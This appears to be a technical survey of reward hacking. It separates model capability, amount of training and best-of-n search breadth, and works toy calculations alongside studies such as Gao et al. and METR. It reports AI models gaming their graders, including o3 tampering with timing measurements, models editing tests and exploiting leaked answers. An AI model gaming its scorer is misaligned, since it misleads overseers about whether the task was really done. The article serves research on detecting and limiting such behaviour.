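# Capability, amount of optimization and search breadth as separate variables in reward hacking

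## What "stronger optimizers hack more" can mean

Reward hacking occurs when a machine-learning system scores highly on a measure without doing what its designers meant the measure to encourage. The usual example is a boat-racing video game. Cassidy Laidlaw's *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* describes how the boat skips the laps and collects points by repeatedly crashing into the wall. Language models now do similar things on programming tasks, such as editing the tests that grade their code.

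Researchers often say that stronger optimizers hack more, where an optimizer is any procedure that pushes a score upwards. For example, the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sets out to explain "why reward hacking gets worse as models get smarter". The word "stronger" can mean that a language model was more capable before anyone trained it against the measure in question, that its developers trained it against that measure for longer, or that someone drew more answers from the same model and kept the one with the highest score. Evidence that one of these increases hacking is not by itself evidence about the other two.

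### Rewards and policies

The proxy reward is the score that a training or selection procedure raises, and the true reward is what the designers want. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Joseph Rogero, 2026), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives everyday examples of proxies: user ratings for helpful conversation, benchmark scores for competence, and passing unit tests (small automatic checks on a program) for working code.

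Experimenters can't measure the true reward directly for tasks like these, so they use a substitute that they trust more than the proxy. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" model in place of human judges. Other studies use hidden tests or a stronger judge. None of these is the true reward, and Vansh Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, asks researchers to state what their independent evaluation measures instead of treating it as an oracle.

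A policy assigns a probability to every possible output for a given input. A language model is a policy because it assigns a probability to every answer it could write to a prompt. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, a scorer rates them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scorer is a reward model, a second network trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. In mathematics and programming, the scorer is often a program that checks the result.

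### An example with three kinds of answer

Suppose a script scores the code a model writes for a programming task. The script gives one point for passing the tests, plus a bonus of up to 0.2 for speed. The model's answers fall into three kinds.

| Kind of answer | Probability | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.300 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong | 0.699 | 0 | 0 |
| Exploit | 0.001 | 1.2 | 0 |

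A correct answer passes the tests at ordinary speed. The exploit fakes a pass and tampers with the timer, so it collects the full bonus but is worth nothing to the user. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, an essay on LessWrong, reprints a real case of timer tampering from METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models. METR gave OpenAI's o3 a task whose score depended on running time, and in one attempt the model wrote code that altered the time measurements, which let it record any duration.

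The model's average proxy reward is 0.300 × 1 + 0.001 × 1.2 = 0.3012, and its average true reward is 0.300. The correlation between proxy and true reward over the model's own answers is about 0.997, so the script looks excellent at this point. A team that checked it on a few hundred sampled answers would probably see no exploit.

The example depends heavily on two features. First, the exploit scores above a correct answer, whereas many real exploits can only tie with one. METR notes that all scores on HCAST, its suite of general autonomy tasks, are capped at 1, so a cheat there can match an honest success but never beat it. Second, the exploit starts out rare. By contrast, Wahi computes a case with five possible outputs in which the proxy gives 0.90 to a worthless output that already makes up half of the base model's answers. Optimization then lowers the true reward from the start.

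### What counts as hacking

Skalse et al. (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. Very few proxies meet this condition. They prove that when all stochastic policies are allowed, two reward functions can be unhackable only if one of them is constant.

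That result makes almost every useful proxy hackable, which leaves the word with little to distinguish. *Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Laidlaw and colleagues, takes another route. It considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under some starting policy, and sets a threshold. The formula, as restated in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), is

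J(π*) < J(π₀)

where J is the expected true reward, π* is the policy that maximizes the proxy and π₀ is the starting policy. The programming example meets this condition. The policy with the highest proxy reward writes the exploit every time and earns a true reward of 0, against 0.300 at the start.

A looser definition is more practical for comparing experiments. Under it, reward hacking means gaining proxy reward in ways that do not serve the true reward, or that harm it. Overoptimization is the narrower case in which proxy reward keeps rising while true reward falls.

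*Confusion around the term reward hacking*, another LessWrong essay, separates two phenomena that the looser definition covers. In "misspecified-reward exploitation", training reinforces a behaviour because the training reward scores it too highly. In "task gaming", a model cheats on a task that someone has described to it, whether or not any training ever used that task's score. A chatbot that learns flattery from its reward model shows exploitation without task gaming. Conversely, training a model on documents about reward hacking can induce task gaming without a faulty reward. The distinction affects what "more training against the proxy" can mean. METR notes in a footnote, quoted in the essay, that models receive no reward for their scores on its evaluations. A model that cheats there has therefore had no training against that particular score, and the cheating must come from something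 earlier.

### Distance from the starting point, and best-of-n

The reference policy is the model before the optimization under study begins. It may already have been trained beyond pretraining. Gao and colleagues started from GPT-3 models after supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations. If a laboratory trains a released model further, the reference policy is the released model, including the effects of all its earlier training.

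To measure how far a policy has moved from its reference, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL distance. For one prompt it is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · ln( π(y) / π₀(y) )

where the sum runs over all outputs y, π(y) is the probability of y under the optimized policy and π₀(y) its probability under the reference. With many prompts, one takes the average. The unit, with natural logarithms, is the nat. KL is not a distance in the geometric sense, because swapping the two policies changes the answer.

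Suppose training moves the example model to 0.800 correct, 0.100 wrong and 0.100 exploit. Correct answers contribute 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.3) = 0.78, wrong answers contribute 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.699) = −0.19, and exploits contribute 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.001) = 0.46. The total is 1.05 nats. Exploits are only a tenth of the answers but account for a large part of this total because their probability has grown a hundredfold. A policy that always answered correctly would be ln(1/0.3) = 1.20 nats from the reference, and one that always produced the exploit would be ln(1/0.001) = 6.91 nats from it.

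KL distance also appears inside the training objective. In standard RLHF, as Wang and colleagues write it, the algorithm maximizes the average proxy reward minus β times the KL distance from a reference model. A high β keeps the model close to where it started, and when β is zero the objective is the average proxy reward alone.

Best-of-n involves no training. It draws n outputs from a fixed model, scores each with the proxy, and returns the highest-scoring one, choosing at random among ties. Engineers also call it reranking or rejection sampling. At n = 1, it is the same as sampling from the reference policy. At larger n, selection changes the distribution of answers, so the model and the selection step together act as a new policy. Gao and colleagues calculate the KL distance between the two policies directly from n.

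### Three variables and the people who set them

Capability is what the base model can do before the optimization under study begins. The pretraining team determines it through parameter count, data and computing power, and downstream developers determine it by choosing a base model. Researchers usually approximate capability by parameter count or a benchmark score, neither of which measures skill at finding exploits.

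The amount of optimization is how far training against the proxy has gone. The post-training team controls it by choosing the number of reinforcement-learning steps, the coefficient β and when to stop. One can measure it in steps, proxy reward gained or KL distance.

Search breadth is the number of candidates sampled before picking the one with the highest proxy score, the n in best-of-n. Whoever runs the finished model sets it. For example, a product engineer might sample eight answers and show the user the best one, or an evaluator might report the best of several attempts. Reinforcement learning also draws samples, often millions, but those are used to update the model's parameters, so they count toward the amount of optimization.

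Different people hold these controls, so the remedies differ. In Wahi's comparison, training teams can use behavioural regularization and stopping rules, while people who select among outputs can cap the sample count and use softer rankings. If capability drives hacking, neither set of remedies helps much, and the developer has to repair the scorer before using it with a more capable model.

Wahi also counts revising persistent prompts as optimization, since a team can repeatedly rewrite a model's instructions to raise a judge's scores. Prompt revision can produce the same failures, but it is not covered by the three variables because it changes neither the parameters nor the number of samples.

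### The argument and its three readings

The reasoning behind the slogan usually runs like this:

1. The proxy reward is imperfect. For some outputs it departs from the true reward.
2. Some of the outputs it overrates are exploits that score as well as good answers, or better.
3. A stronger optimizer reaches high-scoring outputs more often, and so reaches exploits more often.
4. Therefore a stronger optimizer hacks more.

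A proxy is almost always imperfect, but that does not guarantee that high-scoring exploits exist. In Wahi's simple counterexample, the proxy equals the true reward plus a constant. Every score is wrong, but the ranking of outputs is right, so selecting by the proxy does no harm. Errors matter when they reorder outputs near the top. Wang and colleagues describe a common intermediate case, in which a valid proof and a fabricated one receive the same score. Because the scores tie, optimization favors the fabrication only if it is easier to produce, which depends on the model.

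The claim that stronger optimizers hack more rests on the premise that a stronger optimizer reaches exploits more often. The meaning of that premise depends on whether "stronger" refers to greater capability, more optimization or broader search.

As a claim about training, "stronger optimizers hack more" compares one base model early and late in the same run. Once the exploit appears among the sampled outputs, it scores above average, so the update makes it more likely and the next round of sampling contains more of it. Wahi distinguishes the policies a method can represent from the ones a particular optimizer finds, and a run that never samples the exploit cannot reinforce it.

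As a claim about search breadth, "stronger optimizers hack more" compares the same frozen model at a small and a large n. The probability of an exploit stays at 0.001 per draw, but the chance that at least one of the n candidates is an exploit grows with n. In the example, an exploit scores 1.2 and honest work scores 1, so an exploit wins whenever the pool contains one. The claim is therefore almost a matter of arithmetic, provided the exploit outscores honest work. It is weaker if the two tie.

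Read as a claim about capability, "stronger optimizers hack more" compares two base models under the same training budget and the same n. This version needs the extra assumption that skill at finding exploits grows along with skill at the task and matters at least as much, which may not hold. A better model may raise the exploit rate of 0.001 in the example, but it will surely raise the 0.300 rate of correct answers as well. A model that can already solve the task also has less to gain from cheating, since replacing a correct answer with the exploit adds only 0.2 to the proxy reward, while replacing a wrong one adds 1.2. On the other hand, some exploits are hard, and a weak model cannot carry them out at all. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that models of the Llama family were significantly less capable of finding exploits even when the researchers prompted them to look.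 The premise alone does not settle which effect is larger.

### How the three merge in print

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022), one of the first systematic studies of reward hacking, merges capability, amount of optimization and search breadth most explicitly. It defines optimization power as "the effective search space of policies the agent has access to", and treats model size, training steps, action space and observation space as determining it. The agents in the study drove simulated cars, set social-distancing rules in a simulated epidemic, dosed insulin and played an Atari game. Action space meant, for example, how finely a car could adjust its acceleration, and observation space meant how much of the population the epidemic agent could test.

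The four quantities on the list measure different variables. Training steps are the amount of optimization. Action and observation space belong to the task environment, and Wahi asks that comparisons hold these two fixed. None of the four is search breadth in the best-of-n sense. Model size resembles capability, but these agents learned their tasks from random initial parameters, so a larger network had more room to learn but no more skill at the start, whereas a larger pretrained language model already has its skill. Pan and colleagues knew that size was a stand-in for capability, and they remark that larger models do not always make more capable agents. They mostly varied the number of parameters and used the other three quantities as checks, but their abstract lists all four as "agent capabilities".

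The definition also has a logical gap. Wahi proves that when one set of policies contains another, the worst difference between proxy and true reward is at least as bad in the larger set. A larger search space implies nothing more, and in particular not that training will find the worst policy. To fill this gap, Pan and colleagues' definition relies on the word "effective", which limits the count to policies that training can find in practice. This makes the measure of the agent depend on the training budget.

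Gao and colleagues use almost the same phrase, but they treat optimization power as separate from model size. After testing two sizes of language model against the same reward model, they conclude that larger policies "do not increase the amount of optimization power applied" to it. This is an empirical finding for them, but it would nearly be a contradiction under Pan and colleagues' definition, which gives a larger model more optimization power by stipulation.

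Other writers emphasize a single variable. The LessWrong essay on sophisticated hacks stresses capability thresholds. Many recent exploits would have been too difficult for any model from before 2024, so its author expects the rate of difficult hacks to jump when models first become able to execute them, but leaves open what further capability does after that. The essay lists heavier reinforcement learning as a separate hypothesis, because such training may teach models to persist, favor unlikely solutions and pay attention to how evaluation works. Nearly all its examples come from models that had both more capability and more reinforcement learning than their predecessors, so the examples can't be used to determine which mattered.

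In August 2024, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, attributed reward hacking to the length of training (quoted in Willison, 2024). He called a reward model "just a vibe check" and said that RLHF cannot run for too long because the model being trained quickly learns to game the reward model. His explanation does not involve model size. The remark concerns learned reward models and predates the routine use of large-scale reinforcement learning against program-based checkers, but people still complain that laboratories train too hard against flawed scores.

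Even careful work can easily merge capability with the amount of optimization. One of the three forces in Wang and colleagues' theory is "optimization amplification". Their introduction attributes this search pressure to "powerful policies", which makes hacking a problem of capability. A few pages later, they attribute it to training methods such as reinforcement learning, so the problem becomes the amount of optimization.

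### Three measures of the outcome

"Hack more" is as ambiguous as "stronger". Studies measure it as a fall in true reward, as a gap between proxy and true reward, or as a rate of exploit actions. The table applies all three measures to the example. The numbers below the first row are invented to show how the measures behave.

| Policy | Correct | Wrong | Exploit | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward | Gap |
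|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.300 | 0.699 | 0.001 | 0.3012 | 0.300 | 0.0012 |
| Moderately optimized | 0.800 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.920 | 0.800 | 0.120 |
| Heavily optimized | 0.200 | 0 | 0.800 | 1.160 | 0.200 | 0.960 |
| Weaker base model | 0.100 | 0.900 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0 |

Between the reference and the moderately optimized policy, the exploit rate rises a hundredfold while the true reward rises from 0.300 to 0.800. Someone who counted only exploits would conclude that the model had become much worse and miss the large improvement in true reward. The weaker base model never hacks, but its true reward is 0.200 below the reference because it is worse at programming. A low true reward is therefore a poor sign of hacking when the models being compared differ in skill.

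Whether true reward has fallen also depends on the baseline. Gao and colleagues look for the point where the gold score peaks and begins to decline, while Laidlaw and colleagues ask whether true reward ends below that of the reference policy. A model that went from 0.300 up to 0.800 and back to 0.500 would be overoptimized by the first standard but still better than it began by the second. The heavily optimized policy, at 0.200, has declined by both standards.

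The gap is the mean proxy reward minus the mean true reward, though Wang and colleagues subtract the other way round, output by output. Gao and colleagues read it as an indication of how far a policy exploits the proxy, since it measures how far the reward obtained falls short of the reward predicted. The gap makes sense only when both rewards share a scale, and Gao and colleagues recentre and recalibrate their scores before comparing them. Wahi recommends also reporting the two rewards separately and subtracting the gap that existed before optimization began. Without that subtraction, a scorer that overrates every output by the same amount looks like evidence of hacking.

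Gaps can also grow without any fall in the true reward. In one production system that Wahi describes, an automatic prompt revision raised a judge's pass rate for the model's rationales from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting vocabulary that the judge scored highly. The system's precision in identifying defects did not change. This is a large hack if hacking is measured by the gap, but not if it is measured by the fall in true reward. A gap can also arise without an exploit. If a test suite is thin and 20% of a model's answers are ordinary mistakes that the tests miss, the gap is 0.20 and the exploit rate is zero.

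The rate of exploit actions is the most direct measure and the hardest to obtain, because someone has to decide which actions count as exploits. In the example every exploit succeeds, so the gap is always 1.2 times the exploit rate. Real attempts often fail. Suppose one model tries the exploit in 2% of its answers and always succeeds, and another tries it in 10% and succeeds one time in twenty. The second model tries the exploit five times as often, but its gap is a quarter of the size (0.006 against 0.024).

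METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) shows how much the counting method matters. For RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, the evaluators first looked for o3 runs with anomalously high scores. In three task families where this turned up cheating, they then read every run and found far more examples, because many attempts had failed and did not show up in the scores. HCAST scores are capped, so the evaluators could not search for anomalies there and instead had another model read o3's outputs and flag suspected attempts. Both methods produced many false alarms. Across the two suites, between 1% and 2% of o3's runs included an attempt to hack the reward. That figure gives a clumsy failure the same weight as a multi-step manipulation of the timer. This limitation matters especially when "stronger" means more capable, because Rogero finds good evidence that more capable models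 hack in more sophisticated ways, but mixed evidence that they hack more often.

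## Changing only the amount of training

A researcher can isolate the amount of optimization by training one model against one proxy reward and saving copies of it, called checkpoints, along the way. The checkpoints all share the same base model, scorer and prompts. If the researcher also draws only one answer per prompt from each checkpoint, any difference between an early and a late one comes from the training between them.

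### How training moves probability

Each round of reinforcement learning makes sampled answers that score above the average more likely and the rest less likely. In the programming example, the average proxy reward starts at 0.3012. A correct answer scores 0.70 above that and the exploit 0.90, so early training makes both more likely at the expense of wrong answers. Because correct answers start out 300 times as common as exploits, nearly all of the early gain in proxy reward comes from more correct answers.

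The advantage of a correct answer shrinks as the average proxy reward rises. Once the average reaches 1, a correct answer has no advantage and the share of correct answers stops growing. The exploit still scores 0.2 above the average, so further training moves probability from correct answers to exploits.

A simplified update rule makes this exact. Suppose the logarithm of each answer's probability changes at a rate equal to the answer's score minus the current average score. After training for a time t, the probability of an answer is its starting probability times exp(t × score), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Real algorithms only approximate this because they learn from samples. A batch of 256 answers from the example model has a 77% chance of containing no exploit for the update to reinforce. In real training, hacking can therefore start later than the formula implies,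 and at different times in two runs with the same settings.

### The KL-penalized optimum

The coefficient on the KL penalty in standard RLHF, written β in the previous section, is λ from here on, because Gao and colleagues use β for something else. The best policy under the penalized objective has a closed form, which Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, use as an idealized version of KL-regularized reinforcement learning:

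π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp( r(y)/λ ) / Z

Here r(y) is the proxy reward of answer y, π₀(y) is its probability under the reference policy, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Differentiating the objective with respect to each π(y) gives r(y) − λ ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) = constant, and solving for π(y) gives the formula.

This is the formula for the simplified update rule with 1/λ in place of t, so in the idealized case, training to convergence with a penalty λ gives the same policy as training without a penalty and stopping at time 1/λ. The table shows the programming example along this path. The true reward equals the share of correct answers.

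| 1/λ | Correct | Wrong | Exploit | Mean proxy reward | KL distance (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.699 | 0.001 | 0.301 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.537 | 0.461 | 0.002 | 0.540 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.976 | 0.015 | 0.009 | 0.986 | 1.11 |
| 6.8 | 0.985 | 0.003 | 0.013 | 1.000 | 1.19 |
| 20 | 0.846 | 0.000 | 0.154 | 1.031 | 1.65 |
| 28.52 | 0.500 | 0.000 | 0.500 | 1.100 | 3.36 |
| 40 | 0.091 | 0.000 | 0.909 | 1.182 | 6.08 |

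The exploit becomes as likely as the correct answer when 0.300 × exp(1/λ) equals 0.001 × exp(1.2/λ). That requires exp(0.2/λ) = 300, so 1/λ = ln(300)/0.2, or about 28.5. Each then has half the probability, at a KL distance of about 3.4 nats.

True reward peaks much earlier, at 1/λ = 6.8 and 1.19 nats, when the model has learned nearly everything useful it can from the proxy. It falls below its starting value of 0.300 at 1/λ of about 32.8. Between these two points, true reward halves while mean proxy reward rises only from 1.00 to 1.10, so the training curve would appear to have nearly levelled off.

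The outcome depends on the exploit's bonus of 0.2. If the script capped scores at 1, the exploit would score the same as a correct answer, so the factor exp(r/λ) would be the same for both. Exploits would then stay 300 times rarer than correct answers however long training went on, and the true reward would end near 0.997. But the starting ratio differs from task to task. On a problem that the model solves once in 10,000 attempts and cheats on once in 1,000, the same cap would leave the exploit with 91% of the probability.

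### Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning law

Gao and colleagues measured this rise and fall in language models. Their gold model, a reward model with 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the answer it scored higher in each pair as preferred. The researchers held out a tenth of the pairs for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then trained a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. They set the KL penalty to zero in these runs.

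Gold reward first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL distance from the initial policy, and gold reward counted from zero at the start, this formula fitted the curves:

R(d) = d (α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β depend on the proxy. The peak follows by setting the derivative, α − β log d − β, to zero:

d* = exp(α/β − 1)

Substituting d* back into the law gives a peak gain of β × d*. The gain returns to zero at d = exp(α/β), which is e ≈ 2.7 times the peak distance. Without a penalty, KL distance in these experiments grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. If both relations hold, training for twice as many steps as it takes to reach the peak leaves about 61% of the peak gain, and training for 2.7 times as many leaves none.

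Gao and colleagues could hold α constant across proxy sizes, while β fell smoothly as the proxy grew. Because β is in the denominator of an exponent, a slightly better proxy allows much more training before the peak. For example, with invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak comes at d = 2.7, or 7.4 nats. Lowering β to 0.4 moves it to d = 4.5, or 20 nats.

The formula is an empirical fit and does not follow from the exponential path above. It has an infinite slope at d = 0, so Gao and colleagues doubt that it holds near the start of training. They tried a version with a finite slope there, but it extrapolated substantially worse.

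Gao and colleagues also offer an explanation for the two coefficients, linking α to noise in the proxy and β to the reward model's failures on unfamiliar answers. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent random noise, with both normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for good answers and partly for high noise, in proportion to their variances. If the variances are equal, each extra point of proxy reward brings half a point of gold reward on average. This effect, which they call regressional Goodhart, makes the gain smaller than the proxy suggests but never negative. They attribute falls in gold reward mostly to extremal Goodhart, in which training pushes the policy towards answers unlike any the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may go on rewarding length beyond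 the point where it helps.

They did not expect their models to be capable of deliberately manipulating the reward model, and they warn that the law may not hold for models that are. This limits how far the law applies to current systems, which do tamper with their graders.

### A KL penalty acted like early stopping

In another set of runs, Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty and kept both the policy and the proxy at 1.2 billion parameters. A larger penalty made the policy settle closer to its starting point, but the gold score at any given distance from that point was the same whatever the penalty. Stopping the unpenalized run early, at the same distance, would have given the same gold score, as in the idealized calculation.

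At a given KL distance, penalized runs reached a higher proxy reward without any measurable improvement in gold reward, so the gap between the two was larger. Judged by proxy reward alone, the penalty would have seemed to help. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training. PPO also penalizes the policy's distance from a recent version of itself, rather than from the initial policy. This seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty, but they could not identify why.

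A different remedy is to train a new reward model at intervals, using fresh comparisons of the current policy's answers. Gao and colleagues work out what their law implies if a run of total distance d consists of k equal rounds, each with a new proxy and the same coefficients. Every round contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the sum is

R(d) = d (α − β log d + β log k)

If distances add up across rounds, the peak distance becomes k times as large. This can hold only up to some maximum k, but it shows why "too much training" has no fixed meaning when the scorer changes along with the policy.

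### How much data stands behind the proxy

The number of comparisons used to train a reward model also affects how much optimization it can support. Gao and colleagues kept a proxy reward model at 12 million parameters and varied its training data. More data gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Quadrupling the data helped substantially, but training on the same data four times did not. The coefficients α and β did not change predictably with the amount of data, so there was no formula for how much optimization a given dataset could support.

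Aouad and colleagues propose one. They find that the largest achievable gain in gold reward scales roughly as

√( min{ log M, K } )

where M is the number of preference comparisons and K is the KL budget, the greatest distance from the reference policy that training may use. Their model is simple. Each possible answer has a gold reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all answers is relevant to any one prompt. They prove that no policy can gain more than

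σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

The K part of this bound comes from the KL distance alone. For any t > 0, a policy within K nats of a reference that ignores rewards gains at most K/t + tσ²/2, which equals σ√(2K) at the best t. The M part comes from the number of answers compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and about 2pM of them are relevant to a given prompt. The data contain no information about the others, so at best a policy picks the best of those 2pM. The best of n normal draws lies at most about σ√(2 log n) above the mean. Aouad and colleagues also construct a dataset and a proxy that come within a constant factor of the bound.

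The KL budget should therefore grow in step with log(pM). Each doubling of the data supports about 0.7 nats more optimization, and each tenfold increase about 2.3 nats. A smaller budget leaves some of the data's value unused, and a larger one moves the policy further than the comparisons can guide it.

A policy that always gives an answer with reference probability q is ln(1/q) nats from the reference. If raters compare answers sampled from the reference policy, they will probably not see that answer until they have looked at about 1/q of them, or roughly a thousand for the exploit in the programming example. A policy much more than log M nats away can therefore concentrate on answers that no rater has judged, where the reward model's scores are extrapolations. The definition of a proxy in *Correlated Proxies* allows this because the proxy and the true reward can differ without limit wherever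 the starting policy rarely or never goes.

However, the theorem by itself implies that gold reward plateaus, not that it falls. In the construction, the proxy for each answer is the expected gold reward given the data, so answers without data get the average score and a policy has no incentive to seek them out. A trained reward model may instead give unfamiliar answers high scores without evidence, and further optimization then lowers gold reward.

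To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold reward each could support. With the smallest proxy, a linear fit in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variance, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A fit in log M explained 99.0%, and with noisy labels it fitted the smallest proxy slightly better than √(log M) did. The experiments therefore support very slow growth with data more firmly than they support the square root. Aouad and colleagues used no reinforcement learning. They selected or reweighted up to 8,192 answers per prompt from a fixed model and left policy training to future work. An exploit rarer than one in several thousand would usually be missing from such a pool, whereas training can move the policy towards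 it over many rounds.

### What the theorems establish

The impossibility result of Skalse and colleagues concerns the set of possible policies, not training. A policy's expected reward is linear in how often it visits each state and takes each action there, so unless two rewards rank all policies alike, some change of policy raises one and lowers the other. But Skalse and colleagues also prove that useful unhackable pairs of rewards always exist when the set of policies is finite. For example, if the only candidates are the first four rows of the table above, the proxy and the true reward rank them in the same order, so the proxy is safe. One can see early stopping as limiting training to policies for which the proxy is still a good guide.

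Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain why the order breaks down. They represent each policy by a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. In a finite environment these points fill a polytope, a solid with flat faces. Each reward function is a direction in this space, and maximizing the proxy means moving the point as far as possible in the proxy's direction. If the proxy and true reward directions are less than 90° apart, this raises the true reward at first. When the point reaches a face, it has to move along the face in a direction that still raises the proxy, which may lower the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule and prove that it prevents this fall.

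They also counted how often the fall occurs. In small simulated environments, such as grids and randomly generated networks of up to 512 states, they drew pairs of reward functions at random and blended each pair to make proxies at varying distances from the true reward. They increased optimization pressure by weakening a term that keeps the policy random. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. This frequency depends on how they drew the rewards, so it does not carry over to language models. Still, the experiments show that an imperfect proxy can often be fully optimized without true reward falling. Their method computes the policy from complete knowledge of the environment, so the results do not depend on luck in finding an exploit.

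*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers a fixed proxy over a very large space of outcomes. The agent knows its environment and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward, which corresponds to an infinite 1/λ in the table. The paper argues that, under natural conditions, nearly any such objective leads to catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. It defines an outcome as catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold between the values of two baselines. One baseline is a policy chosen in complete ignorance, like a robot with an untrained network that falls over and lies there. The other is a highly capable agent maximizing an arbitrary reward, which may rearrange the world into something unrecognizable.

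In this model, simple or random behaviour is safe, and the right limit on capability gives good outcomes. This resembles the rise and fall in Gao and colleagues' curves, but Marklund and colleagues attribute the pattern to capability. Their agent goes directly to the maximum, so there is no training run to stop halfway. Their argument therefore describes where unlimited optimization leads when the agent is able to carry it out, but not how many training steps are too many. It also depends heavily on the outcome space being large. With only three kinds of answer, as in the programming example, the designer could repair the proxy by adding one fact, that the exploit is worthless.

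### Harder loopholes took longer

Gao and colleagues' proxies were learned reward models, and the policies they trained were small by current standards. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, found the same pattern when they trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The reward was the share of eight votes in which a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged the solution correct. They never updated the judge, and they used the reference answers only for measurement. The reward rose throughout training, while accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 72.6% and then declined. The judge's verdicts also became steadily less correlated with correctness. Runs rewarded by an answer checker reached 77.3% accuracy.

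Kenton and colleagues point out that, without reference answers, a developer could not tell when accuracy had peaked. Early stopping works well in Gao and colleagues' experiments because the gold model's scores can be used to decide when to stop. Developers have no such signal in the tasks where they most need a model as judge, such as open-ended research. Weakening the judge further also made the policy hack sooner, so a stopping time learned from one judge would not be safe for another.

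The difficulty of an exploit also affects how much training a model needs to learn it. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, trained the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics problems whose prompts gave away the answer. The easiest hint was the answer itself, while the others required one, two or three steps of arithmetic, such as 3×3+3 in place of 12. With the direct hint, the reward came close to its maximum within a few training steps. The harder hints took progressively longer, but the reward ended near 1 in every version.

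If a developer had stopped all four runs after the first few steps, the three-step loophole would have looked much safer than the direct hint, even though the model only needed more training to exploit it. In the idealized formula, too, making an exploit rarer delays the hack but doesn't prevent it. If the exploit in the programming example were a hundred times rarer, at 0.00001, it would become as likely as the correct answer at 1/λ of about 52 instead of 28.5.

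An honest solution and one that uses the hint both earn 1 for a right answer. Using the hint has the higher average reward because a model that reasons honestly often gets hard problems wrong, while one that follows the hint is nearly always right. The experiment is limited as evidence for a general rule, because all four loopholes were well within the model's ability and the reward curves do not separate answers copied from the hint from answers the model worked out. It does not suggest that extra training would uncover an exploit that the model could never carry out.

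### Steps, learning rate, proxy score and KL distance

These experiments measure the amount of training in several ways, which can give conflicting results. The number of steps is the easiest to record but means little outside a single set-up. The learning rate sets the size of each update, so a step with a higher rate changes the policy more. The effect of a step also depends on how many sampled answers it uses. Wang, Joshi and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.000001 with batches of 1,024 for mathematics, and 0.0001 with an effective batch size of 16 for programming, so the step counts for the two are not comparable.

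Runs within a single study can also differ in the amount of optimization at the same number of steps. Kenton and colleagues mainly propose adding a critic that argues against each solution before the judge votes. With the critic, accuracy stayed near its peak for many more steps than in the baseline. But they had cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep this training stable, and only half of each batch trained the model to write solutions. The version with a critic therefore received less optimization over an equal number of steps, which could explain some of the delay in hacking. Comparing peaks avoids this problem, and the critic raised peak accuracy by about two percentage points.

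The proxy score measures what training has achieved instead of the effort spent. Gao and colleagues suggest it as an alternative to KL distance because training directly raises it. However, both the proxy score and λ depend on the scale of the scorer, since doubling every score has the same effect on the optimum as halving λ. The proxy score also becomes uninformative near a ceiling. In the runs with leaked answers, the reward could not rise much once the model had mastered the hint, however long training continued.

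KL distance does not depend on the scorer's scale, and Gao and colleagues found clean trends with it for a fixed training method. But it counts every change in the policy, including changes that don't affect reward. A drift in writing style can produce a large KL distance without changing the reward, and a small, well-aimed change can greatly alter the model's behaviour while adding little distance. Wang, Joshi and colleagues saw the KL term grow in much the same way in a run where the model learned to exploit leaked answers and in a run without the leak, so the KL term did not reveal the hack.

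In the programming example, two policies at the same distance from the reference can have very different rates of correct answers and exploits. The moderately optimized policy from the previous section, with 80% correct answers and 10% exploits, is 1.05 nats from the reference. The KL-penalized optimum at that distance has about 96% correct answers and 0.8% exploits.

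## Changing only the number of samples

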